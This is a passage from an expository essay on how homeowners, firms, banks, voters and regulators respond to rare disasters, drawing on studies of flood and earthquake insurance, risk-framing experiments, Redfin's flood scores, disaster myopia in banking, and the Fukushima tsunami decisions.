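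Just outside the zone, where nobody had to buy insurance, the number of policies per 100 buildings rose by about 17, from 26. It was still at the higher level in 2021, nine years after the storm. Nearly all the new policies were of a type that cost about $400 a year and was available only outside the zone, to owners whose homes had flooded no more than once.

Petkov and Ortega concluded that these owners had learned that their homes could flood. The careful learner with a full record would do the same. With the starting belief used above, an owner whose home has not flooded in 50 years puts the yearly chance of a flood at 1/60, or 1.7%. One flood roughly doubles her estimate to 2/61, or 3.3%, whereas one flood raised the estimate by only about 15% in the town with five floods on record. After nine more years without a flood, her estimate is still 2.9%. An owner inside the zone had much less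 to learn, because an official map already showed that she was at risk.

The cheap policies may have helped as well, since it's easier to keep paying $400 than several times that. This evidence also comes from one storm in one city. FEMA released new draft flood maps for New York in the first half of 2013, which could have prompted some of the purchases. Petkov and Ortega found that purchases at the edge of the zone were about as high before the maps came out as after, and that take-up followed the flooding more closely than the new map boundaries. They didn't regard these checks as conclusive.

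Hopkins and Hyde (2026), in *How do risk perceptions change with new information*, surveyed 815 residents of flood-prone coastal counties in the southeastern United States in three waves, the first between the hurricane seasons of 2017 and 2018. They followed 436 of them over time. Floods made people more concerned. Concern also rose more between waves among people who had been through a flood before the first wave than among those who hadn't. Hopkins and Hyde took this as a sign that people absorb the experience of a flood gradually. If so, concern can keep growing while the number of policies falls. The survey measured concern and not purchases, so it can't show whether the same people dropped their insurance.

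People also seem to stay alert for years after hearing about bad weather from friends. Rickard (2024), in *Sheltering from Climate Risks*, used Facebook friendships to measure rainfall where each area's residents had friends, counting only friends more than 200 miles away. She tracked individual homes by matching the details on their federal insurance policies from year to year. After an unusually wet year for distant friends (one standard deviation above normal), the share of homes with insurance rose by 0.1 percentage points within two years and by about 0.15 points within five. The average share was 39.9%, which is high because the data included only homes that had a policy at some point.

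If people simply forget disasters, they should forget second-hand news first, but here its effect was, if anything, still growing after five years. The effect was tiny, though, and five years is too short to settle the matter. In Gallagher's data, the rise in insurance among television viewers also held steady, at between 2.8% and 3.6%, for the first five years. People could keep renewing a policy out of inertia for that long after they stop thinking about floods.

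### Earthquake insurance in California

The Loma Prieta earthquake struck the San Francisco area in October 1989, and the Northridge earthquake struck Los Angeles in January 1994. Between the two, the share of homes with earthquake insurance rose to 40% in both cities, according to the risk-modelling firm AIR Worldwide, although fewer than one in four Californians had it statewide. By a separate count from the California Department of Insurance, the share of homeowners statewide with cover fell from 33% in 1996 to 17% in 2000. Twenty years after Northridge, the share of homes insured in the Los Angeles area was 16%, according to the California Earthquake Authority's *More Californians risk financial catastrophe 20 years after Northridge earthquake*.

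This decline looks like the flood pattern on a larger scale, but it is much weaker evidence of forgetting, because earthquake insurance changed after the 1994 Northridge earthquake. The department lists changes in price and coverage among its causes. The Los Angeles Times (2017) reported that Californians resisted buying insurance partly because they remembered the high premiums just after the earthquake. A study by Pothon, Gueguen and colleagues that drew on data since 1921 is titled *California earthquake insurance unpopularity: the issue is the price, not the risk perception*.

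Take-up halved in four years, whereas the smaller rise after floods took nine years to disappear. People would have to forget unusually fast for forgetting alone to explain the halving, so the change in price and coverage probably caused much of it.

### Too little before, or too much after?

The timing of floods lets researchers measure how a flood changes demand for insurance, but not whether people bought too little before it or too much after it. After Hurricane Katrina in 2005, sales of new federal flood policies rose by 53% nationwide the next year, and by 2008 they were back to their earlier level. Meyer (2012), in *Failing to Learn from Experience about Catastrophes*, pointed out that the decline could be due to people forgetting the disaster, or to their recovering from a fright that had made them buy too much.

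Meyer avoided this problem with two experiments in which he knew how much participants should spend. Participants had money at stake and decided how much to spend on protecting simulated homes against hurricanes. They spent more after losing money in a storm and less after a period without losses. On average, they spent too little against most storm threats. They also cut back when their protection had prevented damage from a storm. Effective protection reduces losses, so people who judge protection by recent losses will tend to abandon it.

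People can become more likely to protect themselves after a disaster, and then less likely as quiet years pass, without holding any belief about probability. In Meyer's illustration, someone puts up storm shutters with a probability that moves part of the way towards 100% after a storm and part of the way back towards 20% after a quiet year. If she starts at 20%, one storm raises the probability to 52%, and three quiet years then lower it to 39%, 32% and 27%. She has no threshold and remembers only her last decision and last year's weather. Storms in this illustration come every five years on average, which gives her far more practice than most homeowners get.

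Whether people buy too little insurance depends on the house. Gallagher thought that discounting past floods would usually lead them to buy too little. But he noted that most owners paid 30% to 40% more than the government's estimate of their expected losses, and that some people who had only seen a flood on television may have bought too much. The moderately risk-averse household described earlier would still buy some cover at that price, because it wanted some until the price was about two-thirds above its expected losses. For the roughly two million homes whose premium would be no more than their expected loss, dropping a policy a few years after a flood is very likely a mistake.

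In New York, it is hard to tell whether homeowners bought too much flood insurance after Hurricane Sandy. Houses just outside the flood zone were a little over a third as likely to flood in Sandy as houses inside it. Before the storm, they had about a third as many policies per building, roughly in proportion to their risk, although Petkov and Ortega thought they were somewhat underinsured. Afterwards they had more than half as many. Either owners just outside the zone ended up with more cover than their risk called for, or owners inside it, many of whom had bought only because a lender made them, had too little all along.

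The rise in insurance purchases after a flood doesn't show that people have a threshold either. A flood might lift someone's estimate of the risk from below her p* to above it, so that she considers insurance for the first time. Or she might have been considering a policy all along, and the flood raised her estimate from 0.5% to 1%, so that the most she would pay now exceeds the price. In both cases, the next year's records contain one more policy.

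## Trials of telling people the risk in other terms

Since the 1970s, researchers have tested whether people who ignore a small risk will act on it when the probability they see covers a longer period. At first they asked people what they would do, and later they recorded what people did.

### Seat belts, one trip or 40,000

In the 1970s few American motorists wore seat belts, although most knew that belts worked, and advertising campaigns had not persuaded them to buckle up. Slovic and colleagues suspected that a crash on any single trip was too unlikely to worry anyone. They added that every safe trip without a belt rewards the driver, who has avoided the bother of wearing one and come to no harm.

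A 1978 study recruited 79 people, most of them students, through an advertisement in the University of Oregon newspaper. Half read the odds of death and injury on one car trip, and the others read the odds over 40,000 trips, or about 50 years of driving.

| | Odds for one trip | Odds for 40,000 trips |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expected to change their seat-belt use | 10% | 39% |
| Favoured mandatory seat belts or air bags | 54% | 78% |

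These gaps are large, but the two groups read different advice as well as different odds. People who saw the odds for one trip also read that seat belts were "just not necessary", and people who saw the lifetime odds read that wearing them was "quite important". A participant could have given the expected answer by agreeing with the advice and ignoring the numbers. Everyone later read both versions, and 80% found the case for seat belts more convincing, but that case still combined a number with advice.

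No one checked whether the participants wore their seat belts afterwards. Slovic and colleagues said they could not be sure that the new attitudes would last or change the participants' behaviour, since they would go on having safe trips.

### Flood risk over 30 years

The same change of time frame made floods seem more dangerous in two studies reported in *The Role of the Affect and Availability Heuristics in Risk Communication* (Keller, Siegrist and Gutscher, 2006). People who read about flood risk over a longer period, such as 30 years, perceived more danger than people who read about one year. In a third study, photographs of houses in a flooded region also raised perceived risk. A longer period may therefore be only one of several ways to make a flood feel real, and perceiving more danger does not necessarily lead people to pay for protection.

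Bradt (2019), in *Comparing the Effects of Behaviorally-Informed Interventions on Flood Insurance Demand*, asked 320 people what they would pay each month to insure an imaginary house. The house had a 1% yearly chance of $75,000 in flood damage, which makes the fair premium $62.50 a month. People who read only the yearly chance offered $58.30 on average. Adding the 26% chance over 30 years made no detectable difference. Offers rose by about $12.50 when Bradt also gave people facts about coastal flooding and pictures of it.

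Bradt's result doesn't rule out an effect of the 30-year figure, because each group had only about 80 people. Nearly nine in ten of those who saw just the yearly chance were already willing to pay something, which left few people to persuade. Bradt also tried teaching people to read a 1% chance as 1 in 100 homes. Their offers fell by about $11, and Bradt guessed that the lesson had emphasized how small the risk was.

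### Choices with money at stake

*Broad Bracketing for Low Probability Events* (Chaudhry, Hand and Kunreuther, 2020) provides the best evidence on time frames, from six online experiments. In the basic version, participants started each round with $95 and chose between paying 45 cents and taking a 1% chance of losing $45. After each round they learned whether the loss had happened, whichever option they had picked. They knew the choice would repeat but not that there would be 15 rounds. Some read that the chance of a loss was 1% per round, and others that the chance of at least one loss in 30 rounds was 26%. Nobody was advised what to do.

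Most of the experiments described the loss as a flood and the 45 cents as an insurance premium. The table shows how many people protected themselves in the first round:

| Setting | With the one-year chance | Increase with the 30-year chance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Abstract gamble | 58.4% | 11.7 points |
| Flood insurance | 62.2% | 15.2 points |
| Flood insurance, with earnings carried over between rounds | 55.5% | 12.5 points |
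| The same, with new participants | 55.6% | 17.3 points |
| Flood insurance, residents of flood-prone counties | 72.0% | 5.7 points |

The effect was smallest among people who lived with flood risk. More than half of them had bought flood insurance at some time, and many would buy it whichever figure they saw. In the second row, about 23% of those who read that the chance over the longer time frame was 26% still declined insurance at the fair price. They are unlikely to have refused because the number looked too small.

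When Chaudhry and colleagues charged almost three times the fair premium, take-up fell by about 10 percentage points, but telling people the risk over 30 years increased take-up by as much as before.

Chaudhry and colleagues had reason to expect the effect of the longer time frame to wear off, because other research had found that people who see outcomes for themselves tend to stop relying on stated odds. The effect mostly lasted through the 15 rounds. In the abstract gamble, the share of people choosing protection fell by about one percentage point a round among those who saw no loss, and it fell equally under both descriptions. The longer time frame therefore raised the number of people who protected themselves but did not slow the decline.

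The main exception was in the flood-prone counties, where a flood in round 4 eliminated the gap in the next round. Insured people there tended to drop their cover right after the flood, perhaps because they thought another was unlikely so soon, while uninsured people tended to buy it. The 30-year description had led more people to insure, so more people had cover to drop.

These experiments are better tests than a questionnaire, but the stakes were small. Only one participant in 100 played for real money, and only one of that person's rounds counted, so a 45-cent premium cost less than half a cent on average. Chaudhry and colleagues cite research in which paying a few people at random motivated participants as well as paying everyone. A bigger problem is that 15 "years" passed in one online session, so participants had little time to forget the risk figure and did not have to weigh the premium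 against other bills.

### Why a longer period is not always better

One of the experiments compared several time frames for the same 1% yearly risk:

| Period | Chance of at least one flood | Increase in take-up over the one-year figure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 years | 5% | 14.1 points |
| 10 years | 10% | 16.0 points |
| 30 years | 26% | 17.3 points |
| 200 years | 87% | 16.8 points |

Nearly all the gain came from moving from one year to five, and the differences between the longer periods weren't statistically detectable. This would fit if some people had thresholds between 1% and 5% and looked only at the number they were shown. The larger numbers may also have persuaded fewer people than they would have if they had covered shorter periods.

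To separate the effect of the probability from that of the time period, Chaudhry and colleagues showed 2,303 people a chance of 1%, 10%, 26%, 63% or 87% over either 10 or 200 years, and had each person decide once. Between the lowest and highest chance, the fitted line for take-up rose by 34 points with the 10-year period but only 17 with the 200-year period, so the longer period halved people's sensitivity to the size of the probability.

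The line misses a steeper rise at the lowest probabilities. Fewer than 40% of people insured against a 1% chance over 10 years, while more than 55% insured against a 10% chance. A straight line would put those two groups less than 4 points apart. Thresholds between 1% and 10% would explain the difference, but so would people refusing because the premium was too high for the risk. A 1% chance over 10 years is about 0.1% a year, and the winners' payouts imply that everyone faced the same premium, which would have been at least ten times the expected loss at that risk.

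Many people don't seem to have worked out the yearly risk. When the stated chance was below 50%, take-up was much the same whether that chance covered 10 years or 200. But a 26% chance over 10 years means about 3% a year, and the same chance over 200 years means 0.15%. People responded similarly to yearly risks that differed twentyfold because the same number described both.

So some of the effect is probably a misunderstanding. Chaudhry and colleagues tested this in the flood-prone counties by showing some people both the one-year and the 30-year chance. Averaged over all the rounds, these people insured 3 percentage points more often than those who saw only the one-year figure, and about 2 points less often than those who saw only the 30-year figure. Roughly half the effect therefore remained when people saw both figures, although the differences were small and none was statistically significant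 in the first round.

Chaudhry and colleagues suggest that a very rare risk, such as 0.1% a year, might need to be stated over a longer period, such as an 18% chance over 200 years. That figure is accurate, but nobody owns a house for 200 years. Five or ten years is easier to defend for a 1% risk, and most participants said they preferred a period of ten years or less. However, some people who had read the five-year chance dropped their insurance after five rounds without a disaster, apparently thinking that the danger had passed.

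### Giving homeowners facts about real houses

When the homes are real rather than invented, better information can lower demand for protection. *Does Good News Wash out the Bad?* (Conell-Price and Mulder, 2025) randomly assigned 884 American homeowners to one of three groups in spring 2021. One group got no information, one read a general warning that any property can flood, and one saw First Street's flood assessment of their own home, on a screen they couldn't leave for 20 seconds.

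Owners who had overestimated their risk lowered their estimates, while those who had underestimated it barely changed theirs. The underestimators had also been more confident at the start, but Conell-Price and Mulder found no evidence that they had information missing from the model or had already protected their homes. The researchers didn't observe insurance purchases, but they predicted from owners' beliefs that voluntary take-up would fall by more than five percentage points among lower-risk owners.

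Hopkins and Hyde found a similar effect in the southeastern United States, where looking at flood maps led residents to worry less and to cut their estimates of their own ten-year risk by an average of 38%. This makes sense if many people start with estimates that are too high, as about half of the homeowners in New York did after Hurricane Sandy. Accurate numbers reassure these people, so a campaign to publish such numbers could leave fewer people insured.

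In Italy, people moved in the other direction, but only briefly. For *The impact of environmental risk information on beliefs and home insurance decisions* (2026), Burro, Castagnetti and colleagues surveyed 300 people in late 2024. Participants had €50,000 to €500,000 in financial wealth, and nearly all owned homes. They were asked how many of 1,000 Italian homes faced a medium-to-high risk from earthquakes, landslides, floods or coastal erosion. Half the participants then read that the true figure was over 800, and answered again.

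Their average estimate rose from 319 to 475, or 49%. They also raised their estimate of how many homes like theirs would be hit by a natural event or catastrophe in the next five years, from 204 in 1,000 to about 356. Some of the increase may have come from general pessimism or an effort to give the researchers a bigger number, because their estimate of the share of past deaths due to circulatory disease rose too, by 14%.

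When Burro and colleagues surveyed 150 of the participants again two months later, people who had read the information gave about the same estimates as people who hadn't. Those who had raised their estimates more were likelier to have asked for an insurance quote, by 3.7 percentage points for each extra 100 homes, but this link almost disappeared without adjustments for earlier beliefs and personal circumstances. The survey found no significant change in purchases, though with 150 people it could have missed a moderate one. Participants also showed little interest in learning more. Only six of the 300 followed a link to more information on disaster risk, and four of those six were in the group that had read nothing.

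The Italian trial isn't a good test of the threshold rule, because most participants didn't think the probability was tiny to begin with. The median participant already thought that 100 in 1,000 homes like theirs would be hit within five years. People who believe that and still have no disaster cover must have another reason, and participants mentioned the cost of policies and doubts that insurers would pay.

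### House hunters on Redfin

The largest trial involved people choosing a house rather than insuring one. Redfin, an American property website, randomly split 17.5 million users into two groups for 12 weeks from October 2020. One group saw First Street's flood score for each home, from 1 to 10, about two-thirds of the way down the page. They could click the score to see the chance of a flood over periods of up to 30 years. The other group saw the same pages without the flood information. In *Expecting Climate Change*, Fairweather, Kahn and colleagues (2024) tracked which homes users looked at, and which they bid on when they used a Redfin agent.

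Showing the scores changed which homes people chose, but not how many people toured, bid on or bought homes. Among users who had been browsing high-risk homes, those who saw the scores were looking at homes with 12% lower flood risk after two months, and they made offers on homes with scores about 57% lower. Users who had been browsing safer homes hardly changed their searches. Responses were similar across income levels, and in Republican and Democratic counties.

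Fairweather and colleagues also estimate that a high-risk home sold for about $7,000 less, or 1.7%, if all the Redfin users who viewed it saw the score than if none did. They extrapolate this to a 21% fall if every buyer in the market had the information, assuming that the effect would keep growing in proportion to the share of buyers informed. Property sites have since published the scores nationally. According to Billings, Calder-Wang and Liu (2026), in *The Price and Distributional Impact of Flood Risk Disclosure*, homes labelled "extreme" sell for 3.3% less than homes just below the cutoff, which are labelled "severe". This measures one step on the scale, so it can't confirm or refute the 21%. The buyers of the extreme-risk homes had incomes 5.3% lower, so some of the flood risk has moved to people less able to afford it.

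Redfin's trial was the only one of these that changed expensive decisions, probably for several reasons. House hunters saw the score for every home while they were deciding, so they could compare homes. Kunreuther, Novemsky and Kahneman had found in 2001 that people need that sort of comparison to make sense of small probabilities. Buyers could also act on the score without spending more, by choosing another house with the same price and number of bedrooms, though perhaps in a less walkable neighbourhood. An insured owner, by contrast, has to pay every year for cover against a disaster that will probably not happen. And a buyer who ends up on higher ground stays safer for as long as she lives there, even if she forgets the score.

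The trial provides little evidence about time frames, because everyone scrolled past a score but had to click to see the 30-year details. It suggests that information works better for a choice people make once than for one they must keep making. In the other trials, the outcomes that were easiest to change were also the least closely tied to whether people protected themselves. A paragraph of text raised Italians' estimates by half, and a few sentences made students expect to wear seat belts, but nobody has shown that either led people to protect themselves.

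### Rules that don't depend on attention

Governments and lenders can avoid the problem by making protection compulsory or automatic. Slovic and colleagues quote George Bernstein, then the federal insurance administrator, who told a Senate subcommittee in 1972 that most property owners didn't buy insurance voluntarily, however much they had at stake. He said they bought fire insurance only once banks required it of borrowers. Slovic and colleagues also wrote that if people didn't keep a lifetime perspective on the risk of driving, strictly enforced seat-belt laws, or devices such as air bags that require nothing of the driver, might be the only way to protect most people.

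The participants' answers hint that people may accept rules requiring protection even against risks they would ignore on their own. Of those who had just read that seat belts weren't necessary, 54% still wanted mandatory protection.

American flood insurance depends heavily on a mandate, which has gaps and patchy enforcement, and also relies on official flood maps. *Mismeasuring Risk* (Mulder, 2021) found that owners whose high-risk homes are wrongly mapped as low-risk underestimate the danger, do less to protect their houses and buy less insurance, even though their premiums are much lower. They must buy less insurance partly because they aren't required to have it, but the official label also seems to shape what they believe about the risk.

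A default is gentler, because homeowners are insured unless they decline. Robinson, Botzen and colleagues (2021), in *Default options and insurance demand*, compared the flood insurance choices of 1,187 homeowners, half in the Netherlands and half in the United Kingdom. Making insurance the default raised the share of Dutch homeowners who took it by 17 to 18 percentage points. It had no overall effect in Britain, though it raised uptake among risk-averse people there and among those who had never been flooded or bought flood insurance. The Dutch increase is roughly the size of the best results in Chaudhry and colleagues' experiments, and it didn't depend on people making sense of a probability. However, the evidence comes from a survey, in which nobody had to pay the premium again the following year.

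Inertia normally keeps uninsured people uninsured, but when insurance is the default, it helps keep people covered. Contracts that run for several years would have a similar effect. If a tenth of policyholders dropped out at each yearly renewal, only 59% would be left after five renewals, but a five-year contract would keep them all until it ended. The nearest real example is the three-year cover that disaster aid required after Hurricane Sandy, which most recipients dropped when the term ended and the price rose. A long contract only delays the decision to drop cover, and it doesn't help owners who never sign one.

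An insurance mandate spares owners from having to think about a rare disaster each year, but politicians have to stay concerned about it long enough to pass the law and enforce it. Only about 5% of Italian businesses had insurance against natural disasters when the government decided to make it compulsory for them. Burro and colleagues report that the requirement was then repeatedly delayed, mostly because politicians struggled to build a consensus for it, and they expect a mandate for homeowners to be even harder to introduce.

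## How companies, banks and governments handle rare disasters

A government that makes flood insurance compulsory has to stay concerned about floods for longer than most homeowners do. Organizations ought to be better than individuals at paying attention to rare disasters, because they can employ specialists, keep records that go back further than anyone's memory, and spread the cost of studying a hazard over many buildings or loans. But the people who run them may have the same habits as homeowners, and they also have reasons to neglect a disaster that will probably not happen before they change jobs.

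### How executives think about unlikely outcomes

*Managerial Perspectives on Risk and Risk Taking* (March and Shapira, 1987) compares how managers think about risk with how decision theory treats it. It draws on earlier research, including Shapira's interviews with 50 American and Israeli executives. Managers were quite insensitive to probability estimates. They focused on critical performance targets and distinguished sharply between taking risks and gambling.

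March and Shapira also concluded that managers tend to ignore very unlikely outcomes, however serious, which is close to the threshold rule. A firm that does this will often be surprised. If it ignores 200 independent hazards, each with a 0.5% chance of striking in a given year, at least one will strike in 63% of years.

But insensitivity to probability can also make managers take a rare disaster seriously. According to the Russell Sage Foundation, which published Shapira's later book, executives imagine scenarios instead of estimating probabilities and are strongly influenced by the need to avoid particularly dangerous results. An executive who asks only how much the firm could lose will worry about ruin even when it is very unlikely. Interviews can't settle whether managers are more inclined to dismiss rare disasters or to worry about them, because executives may describe their decisions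 differently from how they make them.

### Cash reserves after a hurricane

Company accounts are better evidence. *Do managers overreact to salient risks?* (Dessaint and Matray, 2017) studied 15 hurricanes between 1989 and 2008 that each did more than $5 billion of damage, and the quarterly accounts of 11,948 American companies. It compared companies with headquarters in the counties that the hurricane had missed but that were nearest the disaster zone with companies farther away. These neighbouring counties were on average 35 miles from the closest affected county and 390 miles from the worst-hit one.

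Companies hold cash partly as a reserve against sudden losses. After a hurricane, neighbouring companies raised their cash holdings by 1.1 percentage points of total assets, or about $15 million on average, relative to distant companies. They had held about 18% of their assets in cash, so their holdings rose by roughly 6%. Cash rose for four quarters, then returned to its old level over the following year. When cash holdings peaked, these companies were also 62% more likely than usual to mention hurricane risk in their regulatory filings, and those that mentioned it had added about three times as much cash as those that did not.

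The risk of a hurricane hadn't changed. Dessaint and Matray found that a hurricane in a region didn't make another one more likely there in the next few years, and hurricanes have struck the American mainland at a steady rate since 1850.

They argue that the managers overreacted, because a hurricane reduces the market value of a company it hits by about $14 million on average, and the neighbouring companies set aside that whole sum although their chance of a major hurricane was only 6%. This comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because a company keeps its reserve if no hurricane comes, unlike an insurance premium, and loses only the extra return the money could have earned elsewhere. A cautious company might reasonably keep $14 million against a 6% chance of needing it. The better evidence of a mistake is that managers ran the reserve down again while the danger stayed the same, because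 the two levels of cash can't both have been right. Investors also seem to have thought the extra cash wasteful, since it raised these companies' market value by less than extra cash raised that of distant companies.

Apart from frightening managers, a hurricane might bring nearby companies new customers or make local business less certain, but Dessaint and Matray found no matching changes in sales, income or investment. They also found that cash rose at vulnerable companies far from the damage, such as those on the East Coast when a hurricane hit Louisiana, and at American companies in earthquake zones after violent earthquakes abroad. An earthquake on another continent probably wouldn't change those companies' business much, so the managers were probably responding to the reminder of the risk.

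Companies added cash the first two times a hurricane struck nearby, but not after that. Choi and colleagues found almost the reverse among American households, who bought more insurance after a flood if there had been another the year before. Managers may get used to near misses, whereas the households' towns had actually flooded twice.

Dessaint and Matray doubt that the managers had ignored hurricanes completely beforehand, because someone who has just learned that a risk exists should not go back to her old level of protection. But under the threshold rule she could go back once her estimate of the risk fell back below p*. The accounts can't show whether the managers had ignored hurricanes before or had already worried about them a little.

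Banks that lend to companies near a disaster react in much the same way. In *Do Banks Overreact to Disaster Risk?*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied corporate loans from 1987 to 2017 and 40 disasters that each caused more than $1 billion of damage. They looked at borrowers that made over half their sales in counties bordering the disaster area. After a disaster, banks charged these borrowers 0.13 percentage points more than others, or 6% of the usual margin. The increase faded within a year, and Huang and colleagues found no sign that the borrowers' businesses had got worse.

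The increase was larger when a disaster got more news coverage and when the loan officer lived in the affected state, which suggests the availability heuristic played a part. It was smaller when more banks shared the loan, so collective decisions may dampen the reaction. But a bank that holds most of a loan has more to lose, which could also explain this result.

Investment funds respond similarly when they vote at shareholder meetings. Fich and Xu (2025), in *Do salient climatic risks affect shareholder voting?*, examined 357,649 votes on environmental proposals and found that funds whose home area had just been hit by a hurricane were more likely to support such proposals at companies the hurricane had not hit.

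### How lenders come to ignore a crisis

The hurricane studies measure what happens after a reminder. The main theory about the long quiet periods between reminders comes from banking. *Disaster Myopia in International Banking* (Guttentag and Herring, 1986) defines disaster myopia as a systematic tendency to underestimate the probability of shocks, meaning very rare events with very large effects, such as a wave of defaults or a run by depositors.

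In their account, availability makes bankers' estimates of a shock's likelihood fall as quiet years pass, and once an estimate drops below a threshold, they treat it as zero. Suppose that just after a debt crisis, bankers put the chance of another at 10% a year, and that each quiet year cuts their estimate by a fifth. After ten quiet years the estimate is 1.07%, and after eleven it is 0.86%. A banker with a threshold of 1% then stops allowing for a crisis, even if the true chance was 3% the whole time. As the quiet years pass, the bank lends more to risky borrowers and keeps less in reserve, so the longer the next crisis takes to arrive, the more damage it does.

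Competition then spreads this neglect among banks. Suppose the true chance of a crisis is 2% a year and a crisis would destroy half the value of a loan. A prudent bank has to add one percentage point to its interest rate to cover the expected loss. A bank that ignores the risk can charge a point less and win the customer. It has a 67% chance of going 20 years without a crisis, and throughout that time it will look like the better-run bank. Guttentag and Herring thought that competition could drive prudent banks out of the market in this way. Homeowners don't face this pressure, because a neighbour who goes without flood insurance doesn't make it more expensive for anyone else to be careful.

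Bankers have other reasons not to find out how likely a crisis is. They may think they can withdraw their money quickly if the danger grows, or expect the government to rescue them. Their bonuses may depend on this year's results, and they may have moved to another bank by the time the loans go bad.

Guttentag and Herring's main example was lending to foreign governments and companies in the 1970s. In December 1982, four months after the international debt crisis broke out, nine large American banks had claims on Brazil worth 49% of their capital and claims on Mexico worth 45%. Eight of the ten largest American banks had lent more than their entire equity to five countries that were struggling to pay. The law limited how much a bank could lend to any one borrower, but regulators usually counted borrowers in the same foreign country separately, even though one decision by that country's government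 could stop all of them from paying.

Guttentag and Herring acknowledged that none of this proves the bankers misjudged the odds. A flood plain changes slowly, so several centuries of records can give a good estimate of how often it floods. But an economy may change completely between crises, so nobody knows the true probability of a crisis, and nobody can show, even afterwards, that banks took too much risk. Guttentag and Herring compared disaster myopia to a disease that doctors know only by its symptoms. One symptom is that a bank has no information on how much it would lose in a crisis, which suggests that nobody there has considered the possibility.

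Bankers who know the odds but expect a rescue or a bonus will lend just as recklessly as bankers who have forgotten the last crisis, and both explanations may apply to the same bank. According to Knowledge at Wharton, Herring and Wachter later found evidence of disaster myopia in lending on commercial property, where optimism can last a long time because investors have no organized market in which to bet on falling prices and new buildings take two to eight years to appear.

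### The banks before 2008

Haldane (2009), who was in charge of financial stability at the Bank of England, applied the theory to the financial crisis that began in 2007 in *Why Banks Failed the Stress Test*. He called the years from October 1998 to June 2007 a "Golden Decade", in which banks' balance sheets more than tripled. He thought the long calm had led bankers and officials to underestimate the danger.

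Banks estimated their risks from very detailed data, but most of it came from the calm years, so their computer models included little information about earlier disasters. Over the long run, British economic growth had varied four times as much as it did in the Golden Decade, and inflation seven times as much. Regulators required banks to simulate a once-in-25-years shock. In the 25 years before 2007, the largest fall in British output was 1.4%, but the typical once-in-25-years fall over the full historical record was 3.8%.

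Haldane also calculated that an insurer relying on data from the Golden Decade would have charged about 45% too little for protection against any fall in share prices from their current level, and nearly 90% too little for protection against only the rarer falls beyond 50%. A bank using such a model can ignore a small probability without deciding to, because the model estimates it as close to zero. A risk manager who trusts that estimate can consider every risk on her list and still leave out the most important one.

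Haldane noted that the last three systemic crises had come in 1987, 1998 and 2007, and suggested that ten years might be the threshold for risk managers. Three dates are too few to establish that, and a threshold in years differs from a threshold in probability.

His own evidence also supports a simpler explanation, that bankers could imagine a disaster well enough but saw no point in preparing for it. Before the crisis, the Bank of England asked banks what shocks they used in their stress tests, and the shocks turned out to be very mild. One banker explained that nobody had any incentive to run severe tests and show them to management, because if such a shock came, the staff would probably lose their bonuses and perhaps their jobs, and the authorities would have to rescue the bank anyway.

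Cornand and Gimet (2011), in *The 2007-2008 financial crisis*, tried to test for disaster myopia using data on 7,360 banks in 151 countries from 2002 to 2009. They measured risk-taking by comparing each bank's liquid assets, which it could sell quickly, with its long-term liabilities. Risk-taking rose from the mid-2000s until 2007 and then fell, and it depended partly on the previous year's level. Cornand and Gimet concluded that disaster myopia helped cause the crisis. The pattern is consistent with this, but the data don't show what bankers believed, and growing confidence in a rescue, low interest rates or rising house prices could have produced the same rise.

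### Votes for relief

Voters may not reward elected governments for preventing disasters. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) compared American election returns with federal spending on natural disasters. Voters rewarded the president's party for spending on relief, but not for spending on preparedness. Healy and Malhotra estimated that $1 of preparedness spending prevents about $15 of future damage, so voters' response leads the government to spend too little on preparedness.

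At that ratio, a president who spends $10 million on preparedness prevents about $150 million of damage. Much of that benefit comes after the president has left office, and nobody can identify the houses that would otherwise have flooded. The same $10 million in relief reaches identifiable people within months. A politician who judges the odds of a disaster correctly could therefore still neglect preparedness.

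Voters may not know what their government spends on preparedness, so Healy and Malhotra's result doesn't show that they treat rare disasters as impossible. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* reports research that reaches the opposite conclusion about voters' preferences, and puts the damage prevented by an extra dollar of preparedness at $4 to $15. The two findings may be compatible, because people can favour preparedness when a researcher asks them about it and still fail to notice it when they vote. A politician would then gain little from their support.

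### The tsunami calculations at Fukushima

The Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power plant in Japan is an example of how an organization can respond to a specific warning. Reactors 1 to 4 stood about 10 metres above the sea, and the operator, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had prepared the plant for a tsunami of about 6 metres. In 2002, a government research body estimated a 20% chance of a magnitude-8 earthquake and tsunami somewhere along the ocean trench off Japan's east coast within 30 years. For any particular stretch of the trench, including the one off Fukushima, the estimate was about 6%, or 0.2% a year.

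In 2008, TEPCO calculated what such an earthquake would do to the plant. It found that waves of 8.4 to 10.2 metres would reach the cooling water intakes, and that the water could rise to 15.7 metres above sea level around reactors 1 to 4. Another calculation that year, for a repeat of the great earthquake of 869, gave waves of 8.7 to 9.2 metres at the intakes.

TEPCO's managers asked a committee of civil engineers to review the method, which would take years, and didn't build a higher wall or move the emergency generators. They told the nuclear regulator about the 15.7-metre figure on 7 March 2011. Four days later, a tsunami of roughly that height flooded the plant and cut off its power, and three reactors melted down.

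Japan's parliament then set up the first independent commission in its history, known as NAIIC, which reported in 2012. It concluded that the disaster was man-made. TEPCO and its regulators had known since 2006 that a tsunami rising above the plant's ground level could black out the plant. The commission found that TEPCO resisted new safety requirements because they might interrupt reactor operations and weaken its position in lawsuits, and that regulators let it. Regulators had told the power companies that they didn't need to plan for a long blackout because one was so unlikely, and then asked the companies to write the justification for this exemption.

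The decision about blackouts is a clear example of a threshold. A regulator judged a long blackout improbable and removed it from the list of things to prepare for, without asking how bad it would be. TEPCO's managers, by contrast, considered an estimate of the tsunami's height and argued about whether the science behind it was good enough. TEPCO at first defended itself by saying that the estimate, 15.7 metres, was a trial calculation based on an unproven assumption. In October 2012 it admitted that it could have prepared better, and that it had feared doing so would lead to lawsuits and public alarm.

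Hindsight makes the tsunami forecast TEPCO received before the Fukushima accident look stronger than it was. In 2022, a Tokyo court ordered four former TEPCO executives to pay the company about 13 trillion yen for failing to prevent the accident. In 2025, a higher court overturned the order, finding that the forecast had not given the executives enough reason to expect the tsunami. Even people who have studied the same documents for years, and know what happened, disagree about whether the executives should have acted on them.

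### Cut-offs written into rules

Regulators can't require protection against everything, so many rules name a probability beyond which nobody has to prepare. Four of them have very different implications over 30 years:

| Rule | Yearly chance of something worse | Chance of something worse within 30 years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shock that British banks had to simulate before 2008 | 1 in 25 | 71% |
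| Flood that defines the American special flood hazard area | 1 in 100 | 26% |
| River level that many Dutch dikes had to withstand | 1 in 1,250 | 2.4% |
| Sea level that dikes around the main Dutch cities had to withstand | 1 in 10,000 | 0.3% |

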